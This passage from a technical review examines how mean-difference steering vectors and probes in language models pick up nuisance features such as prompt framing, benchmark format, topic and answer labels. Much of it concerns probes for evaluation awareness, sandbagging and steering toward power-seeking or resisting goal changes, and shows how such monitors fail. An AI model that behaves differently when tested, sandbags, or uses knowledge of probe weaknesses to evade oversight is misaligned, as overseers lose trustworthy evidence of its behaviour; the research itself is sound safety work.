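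### Last token or average over tokens

The last token is a common choice, but its activation depends on which token it is as well as on the text before it. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that language vectors worked better when averaged over all tokens, and attributes this partly to position and punctuation effects at the end of a text. A fixed position can also fall on the wrong token. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that a fixed position often landed on padding or an end-of-text token, so the researchers switched to the closing parenthesis after the selected answer.

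Reading every example at the same token, such as that parenthesis or a marker in a chat template, removes differences in the token itself. Any remaining differences at that position come from earlier text, which includes both the concept and any nuisance features. The choice of marker also matters. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compared tokens in the chat template of Llama-3.1-8B and found that steering towards moods succeeded about 73% of the time with vectors from the marker that opens a header and 99% with vectors from the marker that closes it. These vectors came from a trained method, so the gap may be different for mean-difference vectors.

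Multiple-choice data have the opposite problem when researchers take activations at the answer token. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) describes pairs of examples that have the same prompt but end in opposite answers. Subtracting one example from the other cancels the prompt but not the answer token. If the answers are letters, the direction will include a difference between letters unless each letter is equally common in both sets. Tokens before the answer may also carry information about its position. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) builds a mean-difference vector for position A against position D from tokens in the question itself.

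Averaging over all tokens brings in the vocabulary of the two sets. Suppose that all texts have the same length, and that a token type makes up a share f₊ of the positive tokens and f₋ of the negative ones, with average activations c₊ and c₋. Its contribution to the mean difference is f₊c₊ − f₋c₋, which equals

(f₊ − f₋) × (c₊ + c₋)/2 + (f₊ + f₋)/2 × (c₊ − c₋)

The first term is large when one set uses the token more often than the other, and the second is large when the token appears in different contexts in the two sets. Both terms can contain the concept, since angry texts use more angry words and also change the activations of ordinary words such as "the". Both can contain nuisance features for the same reasons. One way to reduce the first term is to compare similar tokens. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) does this by pairing each positive activation with the most similar negative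 one before subtracting.

An average over tokens also dilutes a concept that appears in only a few of them. A third option, max pooling, takes the largest value across the tokens for each number in the activation vector, which preserves brief signals but makes the result more sensitive to outliers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for scoring text on environmental themes, while max pooling worked best for social and governance themes.

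*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), the broadest comparison, tested 19 ways of combining tokens on 17 concepts and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With mean-difference directions, averaging over all tokens gave an AUROC of 0.770, using the last token gave 0.764, and the best method gave 0.780. The choice of method made little difference overall, although the best method beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11 on concepts of medium difficulty. Differences in steering were mostly too small to rank the methods.

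These scores don't show which method gives the least contaminated direction. For bureaucratic language, the positive passages were US bills and the negative ones were Yelp reviews, so a direction for legislation would score well. Concepts whose positive and negative passages came from different sources like this were among the easiest, with scores around 0.94. When the negative passages were copies of the positive ones with only certain words changed, as for hedging and contrast, scores were around 0.4, no better than guessing.

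A direction may also work poorly at tokens other than those used to estimate it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) estimated directions at the last token, scored every token with them and kept the highest score. In every case it reports, this detected the concept less well than scoring the last token alone. The class averages at earlier tokens can differ from those at the last, so a direction estimated from all the tokens might have done better.

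### Very large activations at the first token

The first token of a text often has an activation far larger than the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested each vocabulary entry as the first token in seven Llama and Qwen models. In every model, more than 98% of entries produced these very large activations, though the same entries rarely did so later in a text. Only a few of the activation's numbers are extreme, and they keep almost the same proportions to one another from text to text. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports values as high as 17,536 in a first-token activation, compared with a maximum of 378 in a version of the model with modified attention.

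The first token develops large activation values because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Attention therefore applies the same linear operation to it in every text, which turns its activation towards a direction that an early feed-forward network greatly amplifies. The residual stream carries the large values forward until a late layer cancels them. In Llama 2 7B, the second of the 32 layers creates them and the 31st removes them, so they are present in the middle layers that researchers often use for steering. Full stops and newlines can develop large values in a similar way, by attending mostly to themselves in early layers.

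These activations contain little information about the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that, once the large values appear, the first token's activation points in almost the same direction whatever the input. In PoolBench, directions computed from the first token alone had an AUROC of 0.502, about the same as guessing.

Very large first-token activations can still distort a mean difference if the two sets contain texts of different lengths. Suppose that the first token's activation always has a magnitude of 10,000 and the same direction, while all the others have a magnitude of about 20. In a text of 100 tokens, the first token contributes 10,000/100 = 100 to the average over tokens, and the others together contribute at most about 20. If every text in both sets has 100 tokens, the first token's contribution cancels in the subtraction. But if the negative texts have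 125 tokens, their first tokens contribute only 80, and a component of magnitude 20 remains in the mean difference. The resulting direction would partly represent text length, although no individual token encodes it. PoolBench limits this risk for its rewritten passages by keeping the two passages in each pair within 25 tokens of each other in length.

Leaving the first token out of the average removes this source of contamination but not the large activations at full stops and newlines, which may be more common in one set. Researchers can also divide each number in the activations by its standard deviation, so that a few extreme ones do not dominate. Houghton and colleagues reported results with and without this step. In Pythia-1.4B, omitting it raised the measured overlap between individual words and the noun–verb direction about fourfold, from 0.0055 to 0.0234. In the largest model trained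 on child-scale data, omitting it made almost no difference.

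## How much of a direction comes from the wording of the prompts?

Most of a direction can come from the wording of the prompts, judging by the case researchers have measured most closely. That case is evaluation awareness, a model's representation of whether it is being tested. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built 36 mean-difference directions for this concept and changed only the framing, which is the fixed wording placed around a task to signal the concept. Only about 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings. The choice of framing also determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested. Other experiments suggest that these directions contain some information about evaluation, but less than their scores imply.

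### Probes for evaluation awareness

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, safety tests will give misleading results. Asking the model whether it is being tested doesn't help much, because the question itself suggests a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, instead looked in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B for a distinction between tests and real use. They built their main probe from questions such as whether the model knows it is undergoing an evaluation, with "Yes" and "No" as options A and B. They paired each question once with each answer and took the difference between the average activations for the two answers at the answer token. They balanced the two letters across the training data.

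Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as tests and half as ordinary use. It reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness and not just surface cues.

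Two later studies used the same method to test whether evaluation awareness grows with model size, with different results. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that scores rose with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models and found that scores fell steadily with size in the Gemma 2 family, from 0.756 to 0.586, and moved up and down in Qwen2.5.

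The highest score in Manek's study, 0.873, came from Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models. When Manek asked this model to classify the same prompts in words, it did no better than guessing. Llama-3.2-1B also had the highest score among the 35 models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), at 0.860. A probe that works best on a model that cannot classify the prompts itself may be detecting something simpler than awareness.

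### Thirty-six directions for one concept

Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, which describe ordinary use, and paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing. One evaluation framing states that human supervisors are watching the session. One deployment framing describes an agent partway through a job for a waiting user, and another describes a private chat. The task text was the same in both sets, so the subtraction left only the difference between the framings. Noël computed the directions in ten open models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

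Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, and a direction from a single task had a similarity of 0.99 to the full one. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average similarity of only 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees). That is still far above the value for random directions, so the framings have something in common. Using only the last token instead of averaging over tokens gave similar results, 0.98 for the same framings and 0.35 for different ones, so the differences probably weren't exaggerated much by including the framing's own words in the average.

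Of the variance in the directions, 27.3% was common to all framings, 39.9% depended on the evaluation framing and 31.5% depended on the deployment framing. These shares fit the average similarity of 0.37. For any one direction, 25 of the other 35 share neither framing with it, five share its evaluation framing and five share its deployment framing. If the similarity equals the sum of the shared parts, the average should be

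(25 × 0.273 + 5 × 0.672 + 5 × 0.588) / 35 = 0.375

and Noël measured 0.3749. By this reasoning, two researchers who chose different wording for both sets would get directions with a similarity of only about 0.27.

Taking a benchmark and being watched by an oversight team are different situations, so some of the framing-specific part may reflect real differences between them rather than contamination. The common part may also contain nuisance features. For example, the three deployment framings that Noël prints in full all tell the model that nobody is grading it, so the shared difference could partly reflect the contrast between a statement and its denial. The 27% therefore measures agreement between framings, and the share that represents evaluation itself could be higher or lower.

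### How the framing changes the trend with model size

Noël scored each direction on the same 400 test prompts. The score is the AUROC's distance from 0.5 at the layer where that distance is largest, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3. The table shows the scores for four Qwen2.5 models. All three rows use the same evaluation framing, and only the deployment framing differs.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
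|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first framing would report that awareness grows with size, while one using the third would report the opposite. Across all 36 pairs of framings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Every evaluation framing produced both positive and negative correlations, depending on the deployment framing it was paired with.

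Correlations based on four models can easily be extreme by chance. Noël calculates that even if the trends were pure noise, there would be an 83% chance that every evaluation framing showed both signs. To check for noise, Noël split the test prompts in half at random and computed the trend for each pair of framings on each half. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for using half the prompts. The trend is therefore a stable result of the framing for these four models, but other models of the same sizes might not follow it. The trend also took both signs in six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, though it was positive for 67% of the framing pairs in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2.

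Noël attributes Manek's disagreement with Chaudhary and colleagues to framing, because both published correlations lie within the range of the 36 correlations. Framing could produce such a disagreement, but it may not have caused this one, because both studies built their directions from 203 question pairs, apparently the same set from Nguyen and colleagues. They also tested different generations of models, so their trends were not directly comparable.

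Another possible cause is how the researchers processed the prompts. Noël tried 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as line endings and the treatment of blank tokens. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single component. Chaudhary and colleagues had already found that one model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored much higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

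### Why more framings help and more items do not

To compare models, a researcher needs scores that differ mainly because the models differ. Noël measures this with a reliability coefficient between 0 and 1:

reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models. F is the variance due to some framings favouring some models over others, and I is the corresponding variance for test items. R is the remaining error, k is the number of framings and n is the number of blocks of test items.

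In the four Qwen2.5 models, F was 13.4 times as large as I, and Noël's estimates imply that it was about 47 times as large as M. With one framing (k = 1), F stays at its full size however many items the researcher adds, so the reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 47), or about 0.02. Using more framings divides F by k, and with a very large number of them the reliability would approach 0.54. The same problem appears in the table of trends, where the largest model scores highest in the first row and the smallest scores highest in the third. Adding test items would make each row more precise, but researchers still couldn't tell which row to believe.

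The usual design, with one framing and one sample of items, had a reliability of 0.018. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. Noël estimates that about nine framings would bring the reliability to 0.8, a conventional standard, if the true differences between models are as large as the published scores suggest. With the smaller differences that Noël measured in Qwen2.5, adding framings alone would never bring the reliability to 0.8.

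These estimates are rough because they come from four models in one family. Framings mattered more than items in every family, but by very different amounts. F was 7.7 times as large as I in Qwen3 and 2.1 times as large in OLMo-2. The model's share of the variance was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. For OLMo-2, Noël estimates that ten framings would give a reliability of 0.8.

More examples can still help to estimate a direction if each one is worded differently. In the question pairs that Manek released, the wording changes from pair to pair. A single pair gave a direction with a similarity of only 0.14 to the full direction, while directions from two halves of the set had a similarity of 0.93. Averaging over such pairs is partly averaging over framings. In Noël's own data, every task had the same framing, so adding tasks improved the estimate very little.

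### Two baselines for a probe's score

A surface-text baseline measures how well the words of the prompts alone predict the label. Noël trained a classifier on word counts from some of the 400 prompts in the test set, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the rest. The prompts labelled as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so words such as "choice" and "would" indicate a test, while "write" and "message" indicate a real request. The length and special-character baselines that Nguyen and colleagues used were too weak to show how easily the two groups can be told apart.

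The classifier's higher score does not prove that the probe relies on words, because only the classifier learned from labelled test prompts. But any direction that tracks prompt format could do well on this test set, so a high score is weak evidence of awareness. Researchers can also remove the revealing text and test the probe again. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias got worse after this filtering. For sandbagging, the AUROC was 0.89 on unfiltered text but 0.51 on models trained to sandbag without mentioning it.

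A permuted-label baseline tests the direction itself. It uses the same example pairs but randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which makes the labels meaningless. Noël did this 200 times with Manek's question pairs, in four Qwen2.5 models and with both prompt formats in Manek's code. The resulting directions' average scores ranged from 70% to 116% of the published values. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, and the baseline was 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

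Directions with random labels can score this well partly because the score treats an AUROC of 0.3 the same as one of 0.7 and takes the best result across 24 to 36 layers. The two groups of test prompts are also so different that many directions separate them slightly. Noël required a score to exceed its baseline by two standard deviations. One of the four models passed with the first prompt format, and two others passed with the second. In a wider comparison that included the refusal direction, 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept passed.

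However, the permuted-label baseline may be too strict. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) applied it to steering against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and found that 25% of the sign-flipped directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. If all the pairs differ in roughly the same way, flipping some of the signs shortens or reverses the average difference but leaves it along much the same line. Adding more pairs does not fix this, because the noise shrinks at the same rate as the remaining concept difference. Noël's score ignores the sign of a direction, so reversed copies of the original would also score well. The problem is probably smaller in Manek's data, where single pairs align only weakly with the full direction. It would be worst in data like Noël's, where one pair almost determines the direction.

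The result of Chaudhary and colleagues held up under the one correction that Noël could apply, which was to subtract the advantage of choosing the best layer. The correlation between score and model size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël did not apply the permuted-label baseline because it would have required the original question pairs and new runs of all 15 models. Manek's other main finding, that the best layer for the probe moves with model size, was less robust. Resampling the question pairs shifted the best layer across 26% of the network in the median case and 83% in the worst.

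### Does the probe detect evaluation or benchmark format?

The test set mixes evaluation with format, so Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the two separately. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and four kinds of prompt:

- questions from three standard benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K)
- the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a conversational benchmark
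- the first messages of real chats from ShareGPT
- some of the same ShareGPT messages, rewritten by a language model as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems

Devbunova trained logistic regression probes instead of using mean differences. The first probe learned only from benchmark questions and ordinary chats, the usual contrast, with prompt lengths matched. The second learned from all four kinds of prompt, so each format appeared with both labels. The table shows the percentage of each kind that each probe labelled "evaluation".

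| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Chats | Reformatted chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chats | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe classified almost every prompt by its format. Rewriting chats in a formal, academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect on the probe's labels, so it was responding to the template rather than the tone. Stray answers in some of the rewritten prompts had partly hidden the effect of format. The probe labelled 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation" before Devbunova removed the answers, and about 94% to 95% afterwards.

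The second probe's success is harder to interpret because everything labelled "deployment" still came from ShareGPT messages and everything labelled "evaluation" from benchmarks. The probe could have learned to recognize the topics people raise with chatbots, which would survive reformatting. The test examples cannot rule this out because they came from the same four collections as the training examples. The perfect score on MuTual also suggests that the probe recognizes sources, since the first line of an everyday dialogue gives a model little reason to think it is being tested.

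Devbunova also tested both probes on 920 prompts from two unfamiliar sources, the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. Neither probe labelled any of them "evaluation". Harmful requests can look like real ones, so a model might not recognize them as tests, but the result provides no evidence that the second probe detects evaluation in data from a new source. A stronger test would train that probe on some benchmarks and chat collections and test it on others, in both formats. Mixing the formats did remove most of the error it was meant to remove, and crossing framings in the same way is one of the proposed remedies for contamination.

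Reliance on format may also vary with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* asked six models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. Format and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, and about 60% of those given by models with around 12 billion. A model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its answer. But if the pattern is real, a direction contaminated by format could show a trend with model size even if evaluation awareness did not change.

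### Evidence from closely matched prompts

The strongest evidence that these directions capture more than format comes from pairs of prompts that barely differ. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 such pairs from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. In the paper's example, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. Neither looks like a benchmark question, so the subtraction should leave little trace of benchmark format. The resulting directions still separated real chats from benchmark prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. Random directions did not separate them as well.

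Adding the direction also made the four models that Heidari and colleagues steered talk more about being tested. The average rating for such talk rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. However, at several layers the probe ranked the two groups in the wrong order. Its scores for individual prompts also correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether a model mentioned a test.

In the LessWrong post *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a mean-difference direction reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on new questions with the framings used to build it. On new framings with matching formats, it reached about 0.81, compared with about 0.64 for baselines such as random directions, length and format. Most of the direction's advantage over guessing carried over to the new framings, but the 0.99 greatly overstated how well it would work elsewhere.

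These tests all use labels that the researchers assigned, and a model may not recognize every benchmark prompt as a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested. They tried to predict the sign from activations using four mean-difference directions, which they computed from the original model's activations on contrasting prompts. One direction used the prompt pairs from Hua and colleagues. Each direction's median AUROC over four datasets was between 0.45 and 0.56, so none did much better than guessing.

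The direction from those pairs reached 0.93 on one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. But every prompt there began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. Without the surface-text baseline, the result would have looked like successful detection.

Yet the same direction worked for steering. Adding it raised the share of answers with the sign from 5% to 41% on HarmBench and from 15% to 38% on real chats, and subtracting it lowered the share on real chats to 1%. The direction therefore affects something connected to the model's belief that it is being tested, even though it cannot reliably detect that belief. The sign mostly appeared with exam-like cues, not with cues about a tester's intent, so these probes might be better at detecting other kinds of evaluation awareness.

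## What happens when topic or answer label differs between the two sets?

A difference in topic between the two sets can make up most of a mean-difference direction and cut its steering score almost in half. When the answer label coincides with the concept, steering may do little more than make the model give one answer more often. In most of the experiments below, researchers could test for the nuisance feature directly because they had planted it or knew what it was, whereas in the experiments on evaluation awareness they had to infer what the directions contained.

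### A planted topic

Xenos and colleagues took ten concepts from AxBench and sorted the instructions into five topics by clustering their activations. They built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from one planted topic. For each concept, they subtracted the grand mean from the concept's average activation and compared the result with the direction of the planted topic.

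With the skewed set, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.849. Because Xenos and colleagues knew the topic direction, they could also project it out of the mean difference. The table gives steering scores on AxBench's 0-to-2 scale. The last row shows their own method, which uses no topic labels and keeps only directions along which the target concept's examples vary more than those of other concepts.

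| Direction | Natural mix of topics | 90% from one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.565 | 0.306 |
| Mean difference with the topic projected out | – | 0.583 |
| Contrastive covariance method | about 0.62 | 0.543 |

The skew lowered the mean difference's score by 46%, and removing one direction recovered the entire loss. The contrastive covariance method's score fell by 12%, and its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.071 with the topic direction.

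At a cosine similarity of 0.849, the part of the direction that represents everything except the topic has √(1 − 0.849²), or 0.53, of the direction's length. Steering with the direction therefore moves an activation 1.6 times as far along the topic as along everything else combined. The additive model gives a rough estimate of the effect of a milder skew. If the planted topic accounts for a fifth of the examples behind the grand mean, the frequency gap is 70 percentage points, and the topic vector must be about 2.3 times as long as the rest of the direction. A gap of 20 percentage points would then give a cosine similarity of about 0.42.

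This was a severe test because clustering the activations picks out topics that the model represents strongly, and few researchers would knowingly take 90% of their examples from one topic. The score also combines concept presence, relevance and fluency, so answers drifting towards the topic could have lowered it, as could a weaker concept. The cleaned direction scored slightly higher than the one from the natural mix (0.583 to 0.565). With ten concepts, that could be chance, or the natural mix may have been somewhat imbalanced too.

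### A label that coincides with success

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos studied a case where the nuisance feature is the answer itself. Their main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had to decide whether a statement follows from a premise (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". The model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got nearly all the entailment items right and all 4,957 contradiction items wrong.

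To correct this, they subtracted the average activation over 100 failed attempts at contradiction items from the average over 100 successful ones. But an attempt succeeds only if the model answers "contradiction", so that label is present in every successful attempt and absent from every failed one. Its frequency gap is therefore 1, and its whole vector is included in the direction. The successful prompts apparently also contained worked examples that the failed ones lacked, which would add another nuisance feature with the same gap.

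When Yuan and Vlachos applied the vector only to contradiction items, accuracy rose to 100%. A model that always answered "contradiction" would score 100% on those items too. To tell the two explanations apart, they devised a test called cross-rule transfer:

1. Find types of item that the model already answers correctly at least 95% of the time.
2. Apply the same vector to all of those items.
3. Count how many answers become wrong, and which label the model gives instead.

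If the vector represents the label rather than better reasoning, it should turn correct "entailment" answers into "contradiction" instead of leaving them unchanged. On 500 entailment items, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. False "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298 and accounted for every error. Accuracy also fell, from at least 95% to 35.4%, with a vector built from the model's failures on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs more natural than the generated ones about Alice and Bob.

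A vector from the first principal component did little better. It lowered accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%, probably because the label is a large source of variation in these examples.

Several controls also suggest that the vector reflects the answer label. The most informative one varied where the vector was applied. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Steering only at the label token produced the full effect, while steering only during the reasoning corrected none of the contradiction items. The vector therefore seems to act on the answer rather than on the reasoning before it.

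Another control replaced the vector with a constant added to the model's score for the word "contradiction". On three other reasoning tests, with 100 questions each, the constant and the vector gave identical accuracies. With either one, Llama switched from answering "entailment" to every question to answering "contradiction" to every question, so its accuracy on one test fell from 71% to 29%. Yuan and Vlachos had tuned the constant to match the vector's effect, so some agreement was likely, but a vector that improved reasoning should have beaten the constant on at least one test.

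When steering was applied at layer 2 instead of layer 13, it raised accuracy only from 63% to 79% and made 3,465 correct answers wrong. This is consistent with the vector encoding the answer label and working best close to the output, but many steering vectors work poorly in early layers.

The evidence from transferring the vector between models is weaker. Yuan and Vlachos used a linear map to convert the Llama vector for use in Qwen-3.5-9B, where it raised accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%. A random map had no such effect. The two models may share a direction for the label, but they could equally share a direction for better reasoning.

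A control with shuffled "success" and "failure" labels is also hard to interpret. A vector computed after randomly reassigning examples to the two groups still scored 100% on contradiction items, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. Shuffling should balance the answer labels between the groups on average, but it usually leaves a small imbalance. The researchers scale every vector to the same length, which can turn that imbalance into a full-strength answer-label vector. The result suggests that the answer label dominates the variation in these activations, but it is weaker evidence about the original vector.

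Yuan and Vlachos did not measure the cosine similarity between their vector and the difference between the two labels in the model's output weights, which would have tested their explanation directly. They also write that no steering strength corrects contradictions without damaging entailments, but accuracy in one of their tables is 100% at strengths from 0.25 to 1 and collapses only at 1.5, the strength they used. If those scores cover both kinds of item, weaker steering towards "contradiction" corrected the contradictions without damaging the entailments. A pure label vector could do this if the model already assigned "contradiction" a higher probability on the contradiction items than on the entailment items, but never high enough to output it.

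The result was different in Qwen-3.5-9B, where accuracy on entailment items rose from 45.2% to 74.2% in the same test. Qwen's vector pushed towards "entailment", and false "contradiction" answers fell from 270 to 129. Qwen did not handle those items well to begin with, so this is not a valid test of cross-rule transfer, but a label vector would produce this change. On a different reasoning test, the same vector lowered Qwen's accuracy from 78% to 22%.

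A third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B, rarely gave its answers in the required format. Steering raised its accuracy from 0% to 100% on two of the three reasoning tests. Yuan and Vlachos conclude that the vector forced the model to use the format, with a label that happened to be correct. However, on one of those tests the steered answers included both labels and were all correct, so a push towards one label cannot explain the result. The vector may have encoded the format and allowed the model to report answers it could already work out.

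### When the labels are balanced

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that the answer letter can affect steering even when each letter is equally common in the training data. The researchers steered Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B chat models on 40 multiple-choice datasets. They measured steerability, which is how quickly the model's preference for the intended answer grows as steering gets stronger. In several datasets, steering shifted the model's preference away from the intended answer on almost half of the questions.

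Tan and colleagues suspected that the vectors had picked up features of the answer format. How well a vector steered the model depended on the letter of the intended answer and on whether that answer was "Yes" or "No", and they called both effects steerability bias. For example, a vector for accepting changes to the model's goals worked better when the intended answer was B, while a vector for awareness of being a language model worked better when it was A. "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No". These two factors explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others.

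Unequal frequency does not easily explain this, because Tan and colleagues describe the split as equal, and chance would not produce a general preference for "Yes". Still, random assignment of the options would usually leave a small imbalance. With 400 training questions, the typical gap in the frequency of A between the two sets would be about five percentage points, which could matter if the vector for the letter is long. The preferred letter also varied between datasets with no clear pattern, as it would if the imbalance arose by chance. Researchers can make the balance exact by showing every question in both orders, as *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does when it compares answer letters. This would not stop the letter from changing how the model responds to the vector.

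Later work focuses more on how consistently a model represents the behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* used 36 datasets of the same kind with the same Llama model. Steering moved about a third of the questions the wrong way overall, and between 3% and 50% in individual datasets. It worked better when the differences within pairs pointed in much the same direction as their average. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly. Nuisance features could also contribute, since pairs that differ in many unrelated ways would have inconsistent differences too.

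The experiments in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also varied the training prompts, for example by adding instructions or worked examples. Vectors from the same questions but different prompt types had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86. Repeated samples with one prompt type gave vectors with similarities above 0.99, so sampling noise did not cause these differences. Yet no prompt type produced vectors that steered clearly better than the others. The planted topic lowered the steering score, but these results show that a large change in direction does not always do so. This may be because the test measured only the model's preference between two answers, so it could miss a push along an unrelated direction.

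Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = |d|² / (variance within the positive set + variance within the negative set)

Here |d| is the length of the mean difference, and each variance is summed over all dimensions. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. In artificial data with a known concept direction, it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction.

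The artificial data contained no systematic contamination, however, because the unwanted features followed the same distribution in both sets. An unbalanced feature can raise the ratio while making the direction worse. In the earlier example, the concept vector has length 2, the topic vector has length 5 and the noise has a variance of 1 along each axis. With balanced topics, the ratio is 4/16.5, or 0.24, and the expected mean difference equals the concept vector. When the topic appears in every positive example and no negative one, the ratio rises to 29/4, or 7.25, but the cosine similarity with the concept falls to 0.37. A high ratio can therefore suggest that a vector will have a strong effect, but it doesn't show that the vector represents the intended concept. Consistent differences between pairs don't show this either, because a fixed phrase or label makes every pair differ in the same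 way.

### Random and coordinated errors

The corruption experiments by Anderson and colleagues show when a different kind of average can help. As described earlier, random text and swapped labels mostly shortened their vectors, while examples of another behaviour turned them. The amount of turning depends on how the two behaviours are related. If a share r of the pairs demonstrates another behaviour with vector w, the expected mean difference is

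(1 − r)v + rw

In Llama-3.2-3B, the vector for coordinating with other AI systems had a cosine similarity of −0.67 with the vector for resisting changes to the model's goals, and 0.80 with the vector for power-seeking. For each of these two values, the table shows the length relative to v and the cosine similarity with v that the formula predicts, assuming that v and w have the same length.

| Share of pairs replaced | Opposing behaviour (−0.67): length, cosine | Similar behaviour (0.80): length, cosine |
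|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84, 1.00 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.68, 0.98 | 0.97, 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.55, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.98 |
| 40% | 0.45, 0.75 | 0.95, 0.97 |

The direction barely changes until the share of opposing examples exceeds 20%, which fits the finding that steering tolerates 10 to 20% corruption. Up to that point, these examples mainly shorten the vector, and a researcher can compensate by steering more strongly.

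Injected examples of a similar behaviour are easier to miss because they hardly change the vector's length or angle. Anderson and colleagues found that they sometimes improved steering towards the intended behaviour but also strengthened the injected one. By the formula, replacing 30% of the coordination pairs with power-seeking pairs raises the vector's cosine similarity with power-seeking from 0.80 to 0.90. A researcher who tested only for coordination could conclude that the data were fine. In some tests on the two 7-billion-parameter models, however, the injected behaviour did not increase.

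Anderson and colleagues tried to undo the damage with robust averaging, which limits the influence of unusual examples. The method that worked best, by Lee and Valiant, uses the ordinary average to estimate the centre of the data, then averages again with less weight on examples far from that centre. When the corruption was random text, steering was as good as with clean data until corruption exceeded 30%. When it was swapped labels, the method restored much of the vector's lost length but did little to correct its angle, and steering nearly matched the clean result except at 40% corruption.

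Robust averaging also removed most of the effect of opposing behaviours, but its results with similar behaviours were inconsistent. When power-seeking examples replaced some of the wealth-seeking ones, it turned the vector further towards power-seeking. Anderson and colleagues explain that the method had treated genuine examples as outliers.

The difference comes from how far the bad examples lie from the good ones. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. A typical good example is then about 6.4 from the average. A bad example displaced by 20 in some direction is about 21 away, so the method can easily give it less weight. One displaced by only 2 is about 6.7 away, almost the same as a good example. Random text can produce activations unlike those of any real answer, while a similar behaviour produces only a small displacement. But if every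 bad example has the same small displacement, together they shift the average, even though no single example stands out.

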